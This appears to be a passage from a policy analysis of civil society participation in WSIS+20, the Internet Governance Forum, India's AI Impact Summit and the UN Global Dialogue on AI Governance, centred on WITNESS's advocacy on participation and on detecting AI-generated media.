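Outsiders had the most opportunity to contribute early on. The UN published the first full text, the General Assembly's *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025), and posted written comments on it, such as the Universal Postal Union's *WSIS+20 UNGA resolution Zero Draft* (2025). The draft received 75 responses, according to the IGF (2025) summary of an October call. In ICANN's *NCSG Membership Work Session* (2026), Sukriti Govil of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi praised the online meetings held across time zones, which she said had enabled a lot of participation from the Global South.

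The timetable then became much tighter. Going by the file names, the UN General Assembly's *WSIS+20 Rev2* (2025) dates from 3 December, the third revision from 11 December and the fourth from 13 December, four days before adoption. Those dates left fewer than seven working days to comment on each version before the next one or the vote.

The late drafts mattered because governments still disagreed widely. Afnic, which manages France's .fr domain, reports that objections to one version affected several dozen paragraphs. The fourth revision also met opposition, and the President of the General Assembly had to step in. Afnic still praises the consultation's openness, but according to Govil, India's government said the UN could have run the process more transparently and organised it better.

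In July 2025, the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales listed "silence procedures" among the barriers to Global South participation, along with visas and costs, in its outcome document from a session on the subject. Under a silence procedure, a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. Civil society groups can't object themselves, so they have to find a government willing to do it for them.

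### The IGF's next twenty years

Martins dos Santos spoke about the review twice at the June 2025 IGF in Norway. On 25 June she said from the floor that people talk a lot about inclusion but often forget to address the gaps, including "differences in levels of participation". Her example was that morning's session on AI and the future of work, which had no civil society perspective. She also did not want the Global North's view of AI to dominate the review. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #15 Building Bridges for WSIS Plus a Multistakeholder Dialogue* (2025) labels her only as "Audience", but the moderator calls her Bruna.

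The next day she spoke for the strategy working group and invited people to a panel in Geneva on the IGF's next twenty years. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she wanted a more stable mandate and a discussion that went beyond renewing it. She hoped the forum would remain a "clearinghouse" that brings together information from many bodies and gives early warning of new problems. She also wanted young people to take part. She did not say in this short announcement how the IGF should close the gaps she had described the day before.

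The final text, the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/80/173* (2025), made the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) permanent, giving it the stable mandate Martins dos Santos had wanted. Its supporters no longer have to defend its existence every ten years. In June, Eugenio Garcia of Brazil's foreign ministry had called permanence possible "low-hanging fruit" because he saw some consensus on it among delegations in New York.

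The agreement could still prove fragile. According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, the United States dissociated itself from various provisions when the agreement was adopted. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries, regretted that the text left out the principle that richer countries should carry more of the burden. According to the ICANN transcript, a speaker named David, from a coalition of technical organisations, said in March 2026 that many Global South states had accepted the outcome on the condition that the multistakeholder model work for everyone. The Secretary-General's proposal for funding the IGF was due by the end of September 2026.

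At the same session, Esterhuysen said there was still no formal, bottom-up way for people to take part in the review's follow-up. The WSIS Forum in Geneva is open to all, but regional and national follow-up is ad hoc. UN commissions have led it in Africa and Latin America, but less so in Asia. She thought the IGF's national and regional forums could take on this role.

### Why governments would listen

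Martins dos Santos's case for multistakeholder processes depends on her claim that nothing obliges governments to hear civil society, so the process has to guarantee it a place. The claim is too strong within countries. In Riyadh, Esterhuysen asked Lois how a government that supports multistakeholder cooperation differs from one that only meets its constitutional duties on public participation. Lois said Switzerland holds many consultations and its citizens vote on many issues. Martins dos Santos herself said the problem depends on the country. Her claim is more convincing for UN negotiations, because the people affected by a text cannot vote out the diplomats who wrote it.

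Her own examples were Brazil's internet rights law, the Marco Civil, and its data protection law. Congress gave final approval to the Marco Civil on 22 April 2014, and President Dilma Rousseff signed it the next day at the first NETmundial.

The two laws are good evidence that civil society can help write binding rules, but weaker evidence that a multistakeholder model can make governments listen. By her account, the rapporteurs, the members of parliament responsible for each bill, brought people together, and they had the power to put what they heard into the text. They also answered to Brazilian voters. An IGF session has nobody in that position, and a UN diplomat takes instructions from a ministry at home.

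Lina, the audience member in Riyadh who thought that only lawsuits, fines and damage to reputation change how technology companies behave, also said that billions of dollars are spent on lobbying to stop regulation. That supports Martins dos Santos's point about whom governments hear. But fines require a law, and if civil society helps to write it, as in Brazil, consultation is a step towards enforcement.

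Lina's objection is harder to answer where no law is expected. Alves replied that Meta supports open rule-making, and that a child safety group at the IGF had grown into a community that still works on the problem. She did not name any change the company had made as a result.

At the session on 25 June, Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change raised a different difficulty while discussing a Swiss proposal about the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, where governments review progress on WSIS. She warned that private interests could set the commission's agenda, and said that private philanthropists had already decided which illnesses the World Health Organization treats as priorities. Lois replied that the Swiss wanted all groups included, not private interests in particular. But a rule that admits campaigners also admits companies, which can send more people. Martins dos Santos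 accepts this because she says the model fails if any group is missing. Her position therefore depends heavily on the first São Paulo guideline, and on someone paying for the information, resources and skills that weaker groups need.

Esterhuysen recalled that at the original WSIS, civil society members had to agree on a single statement before each chance to speak on an agenda item, and governments took those statements "quite seriously". Agreement was very difficult to reach, and small groups may have lost some of their message. But diplomats can more easily pick what suits them from 75 separate responses than from one agreed position.

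Any such guarantee also has to cover the subjects that governments are negotiating. At the same June session, Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society said that the early outline of the WSIS+20 text mentioned the multistakeholder approach only in its section on internet governance. He found the tone of the sections on data and AI much more multilateral.

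## AI summits and the UN dialogue on AI governance

A series of international AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, and the UN added a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Martins dos Santos has said little on record about either since she joined WITNESS, so most of the positions below are the organisation's.

Martins dos Santos moderated the first panel at a meeting on trust in digital content in Geneva on 8 July 2026, the day after the first UN Dialogue ended. WITNESS and the Forum on Information and Democracy organised the meeting for officials, aid workers, journalists and technology companies. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), she asked who is harmed when trust in information collapses. She also urged participants to "draw a line through" their many parallel efforts instead of each "creating little wheels". The meeting's rules kept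 most speakers anonymous, and WITNESS published only these parts of her remarks.

Her dislike of parallel efforts matches the IGF strategy group's objection to creating a new forum for every technology. In June 2025 she also said that the Global North's view of AI should not dominate the WSIS+20 review. These two concerns are hard to reconcile in the UN Dialogue. It is one more process for small organisations to follow, but according to ITU (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres presented it as the first to give "every country a seat at the table".

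### The summit in New Delhi

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series to be held in the Global South. WITNESS's *Trust in What We See* describes the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris as dominated by catastrophic risk and technical safety, which is truer of Bletchley than of Paris. India instead emphasised AI for the informal economy, low-cost AI and wider access to computing power. Civil society had long asked for these things, and WITNESS welcomed the change.

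But it called a development agenda without human rights incomplete. It cited a warning from Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute that poorer countries may advertise their populations to AI companies for the sake of economic growth, with little attention to harm.

Four of WITNESS's five requests to the summit concerned the regulation of AI-generated media:

- Governments should hold AI developers responsible for it as well as the platforms that carry it.
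- Standards for recording where a piece of content came from should be open, and should work across platforms and borders.
- Rules should not assume that automated detection is reliable.
- Transparency rules should cover how people make and label synthetic content, without giving governments more control over what others see.

The fifth was for frontline organisations to have "substantive roles in shaping outcomes". WITNESS wrote that hosting a summit in the Global South was welcome, but that "symbolism without structural inclusion is insufficient".

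WITNESS had more visible success with an ordinary Indian consultation, where there was a draft people could propose changes to. In November 2025 it commented on the ministry's draft rules for AI-generated content, with guidance from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. The final rules came into force on 20 February 2026, during the summit. The government had dropped a requirement that labels cover 10 per cent of the image and added exemptions for routine editing and translation, both of which WITNESS counts among its recommendations. It kept mandatory automated verification, and platforms may have as little as three hours to take content down. Other groups may have asked for the same changes, so WITNESS's share of the credit is uncertain.

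Civil society gathered in Delhi in large numbers, though much of the discussion took place alongside the summit. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, campaigners, investors and academics, ran two events there with Delhi's Centre for Communication Governance, its partner in MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance. The first drew close to 300 people from academia and civil society. The second, on 17 February, drew over 400 people from more than 55 countries, and the Indian government recognised it as an official satellite event.

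The Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* breaks down attendance at the second event. Civil society made up 40 per cent of participants, government 13 per cent and industry 10 per cent. By region, 31 per cent came from South Asia, 22 per cent from North America, 18 per cent from Africa, 13 per cent from Europe and 7 per cent from Latin America. Excluding South Asia, the host region, half of the participants came from North America and Europe. That share is high for an event designed to bring out southern perspectives, and it would have been higher without travel grants. The organisers supported 52 civil society leaders, most of them from the Global South. If all 52 came to the second event, they made up about one in eight participants, compared with fewer than one in 25 at the 2025 IGF.

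These figures are for a side event, so they don't show who spoke or decided anything at the summit itself. The organisers' account of the summit contains evidence for both sides. They say their first event made room for critical conversations that were "largely absent from the main Summit proceedings", but also that they contributed to two of the summit's expert groups and helped inform voluntary industry commitments on multilingual AI. Those contributions go beyond attendance, although companies led the work on the commitments and nobody can enforce them.

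Supporters of the summit would add that it changed what later forums discussed. Narayanan and Danish (2026) argue that the UN's AI Dialogue should build on the summit's momentum. Their brief, *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, was written for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

### How outsiders could take part in the UN Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Consultations had begun in January, and organisations outside government had several ways in.

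1. **Written comments.** The UN's form asked for short answers, mostly of up to 300 words, on priorities, on who was missing from AI discussions and on the format of the Dialogue itself.
2. **Consultations.** The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, held meetings online and in person.
3. **Co-chairing a session.** Governments and other organisations could apply to lead the thematic discussions. The United Nations wanted a minister or similar figure from a government and a "senior representative" from anyone else.
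4. **Speaking.** Governments signed up through the UN's own system for delegations and everyone else through a separate online form, according to a letter from the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar (2026).

People also had to register to attend, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* warned that the arrangements might differ from session to session.

The attendance figures vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. An organiser at a press briefing during the event cited more than 4,000 participants, 1,800 entities and 1,500 written submissions (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The higher numbers may include people who registered but did not attend. On either count, the two days gave only a small fraction of those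 present time to speak.

### What WITNESS and its coalition asked for

WITNESS (2026) and the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a group of 25 organisations to which it belongs, both filed submissions dated 7 May. Much of the text about participation is the same in both. They asked the UN to:

- give non-governmental participants at least half of the speaking time, in formats that let them and governments answer each other;
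- appoint a civil society liaison to the co-chairs;
- report regularly on which contributions it had used and which it had not;
- set up working groups between the yearly sessions and pass results on to other forums, such as the IGF;
- help with travel costs, provide low-bandwidth access and protect participants from reprisals;
- consider visas and safety when choosing host countries.

The last request is close to what Martins dos Santos said in Riyadh about the IGF. WITNESS credits several of the other requests to MAP-AI's submission, and both documents endorse an earlier letter signed by Derechos Digitales and more than thirty organisations. The repetition shows agreement, but it also means there are fewer separate opinions than submissions. Companies are non-governmental too, so they could take up some of the half of speaking time requested for non-governmental speakers.

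WITNESS says it asked for regional balance among panellists, an open process for nominating them and a chance for civil society to speak without signing up beforehand. It also wanted the Dialogue to name non-consensual AI-generated sexual images as a specific harm, because the usual category, technology-facilitated gender-based violence, is so broad that it can hide how fast this harm is growing.

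The coalition went further on substance, asking for "red lines", meaning recommendations to prohibit uses of AI that break human rights law, and a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality. It also criticised past summits for focusing narrowly on AI safety, and asked the Dialogue to address harms people already experience, such as exploitation in data labelling. The coalition's paragraph on technical standards repeats WITNESS's almost word for word, including the phrase "our engagement", so WITNESS probably drafted it.

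### What happened to the requests

Five civil society coalitions reviewed the Dialogue three weeks later in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs' stewardship and asked the UN to continue the online and regional consultations. But they said that opportunities for governments and others to engage directly "remained limited", and that women and Indigenous Peoples were not well enough represented. They asked again for help with visas. They also asked the UN to confirm speakers explicitly and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead, which suggests that some speakers had been unsure whether they would speak.

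WITNESS helped write this review through two of the five coalitions, so the people judging the results had also made the requests. In its own, harsher assessment, WITNESS said that "naming harms is not the same as governing them" and that the Dialogue had brought in only a limited set of civil society voices.

The UN opened applications to co-chair sessions, which partly met the request for open nominations. The President of the General Assembly had appointed the two main co-chairs months before the submissions, so the regional balance between them was already settled. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the UN with asking how to design the Dialogue instead of assuming the answer, but say it remains unclear how far it will use the suggestions in the written comments.

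UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs identified: AI's promise for development, the gaps in infrastructure and skills between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international and multistakeholder cooperation. The list does not include red lines on prohibited uses or the working group on authentic content that WITNESS had proposed and the five coalitions had endorsed.

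The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Meeting in New York will not ease the visa problem, but some requests may still succeed. The coalitions want the new co-chairs to use this month's IGF in Nairobi to consult on the agenda.

### Why WITNESS ties participation to substance

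WITNESS works with people who film human rights abuses. It wants them to have a say in AI rules because tools that detect AI-generated media can fail in the conditions where these people work, and the tools' designers may not notice.

A detection tool estimates whether a video, image or recording is fake. Its developers measure its accuracy on a set of test files, so the result depends on which files they choose. WITNESS cites low-resolution video as an example. A phone video loses fine detail when people forward it several times, which leaves less evidence for a tool that looks for traces of AI in that detail. If the test files are all sharp, the tool can score well and still misjudge the forwarded video. It can let a fake pass as real, or label genuine footage of abuse as fake and so help officials dismiss it, an advantage that WITNESS and others call the "liar's dividend".

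WITNESS's *Policy submissions & advisory opinions* records its attempts to change how detection tools are tested. WITNESS wrote its own benchmark, TRIED, for judging whether these tools work in real conditions, and in May 2025 it asked the US standards agency NIST to include the benchmark in AI standards. The timing matters because under rules like India's, which require automated verification and give platforms a few hours to act, a wrong result can get a video deleted before the person who filmed it can contest the decision.

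The argument is plausible, but WITNESS's submission to the Dialogue gives no error rates by region, and poor-quality video is common everywhere. A developer could also collect better test files without giving anyone a seat at a UN meeting. WITNESS's case is stronger on deciding which mistakes are acceptable. A person documenting a massacre would rather a platform delete too little than too much. The platform may prefer the opposite, and better data will not settle that disagreement.

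### Does the Global North set the agenda?

At the Dialogue, by contrast, the formal signs make it hard to describe the agenda as written in the North. According to Aneja and Gupta, one of the two co-chairs came from Central America, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. That share is less striking than it sounds, since more than three-quarters of the world's people live there and "Asia" includes rich countries such as Japan. Civil society sent more suggestions than any other group.

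Money and computing power are unevenly distributed. All ten sponsors of the 17 February event in Delhi, including Google, Amazon and the MacArthur Foundation, are headquartered in the United States or Europe, and four of the seven preparatory events took place in Europe. Southern organisations depended on northern money to take part in a summit in the South, though this does not prove that the sponsors chose the topics. In a joint statement to the Dialogue, reported in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, two coalitions said that a handful of US and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. Because China holds part of that capacity, "Global North" is an imprecise term for where computing power is concentrated.

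At least ten of the coalition's 25 members are based in the Global South, including Data Privacy Brasil, Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria and ICT Watch in Indonesia. Martins dos Santos brings Brazilian experience to these meetings, but WITNESS, which now employs her to do this work, is based in New York and lists her as living in Berlin.

The Global South also has no single agenda, contrary to what the charge implies. At the Delhi summit, the Indian government chose the themes, and some of its strongest critics were Indian. Aneja and Gupta of Digital Futures Lab similarly argue that the UN Dialogue took for granted that more access to AI is good, and left out who profits and whether AI helps development at all. Many southern governments want that access, so southern campaigners can still find their own concerns missing from an agenda those governments set.

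### The case for smaller summits

A meeting of 3,000 people can compare positions but is poorly suited to negotiation. Governments that want specific commitments have reason to start with the few countries and companies that build the most powerful AI systems, since promises about those systems mean little unless their developers make them. The Dialogue was weaker because the United States took little or no part and, as WITNESS noted, some major developers did not attend.

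The G7 summit that France hosted earlier that summer was much smaller. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the summit's commitments included designing AI systems to suit the user's age and coordinating measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. These are more specific than the Dialogue's four areas of agreement. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions.

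The drawback of a small group is that its members choose their guests. Brazil's government might well have influenced the G7's position, but it could not have insisted on attending, and Brazilian campaigners would have had to go through their government. The commitments may also shape products used in countries that had no part in the talks. The members wanted to move from separate national rules to a common framework "among advanced economies", and companies could then offer that framework to everyone else as the standard.

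Organisers can include southern civil society in small groups if they want to. At the Delhi summit, expert groups gave input on the multilingual AI commitments, and a research centre in Delhi took part in two of those groups. Southern experts knew things about multilingual AI that the companies needed to know. On red lines, civil society was asking companies and governments to give something up and had much less to offer them in return.
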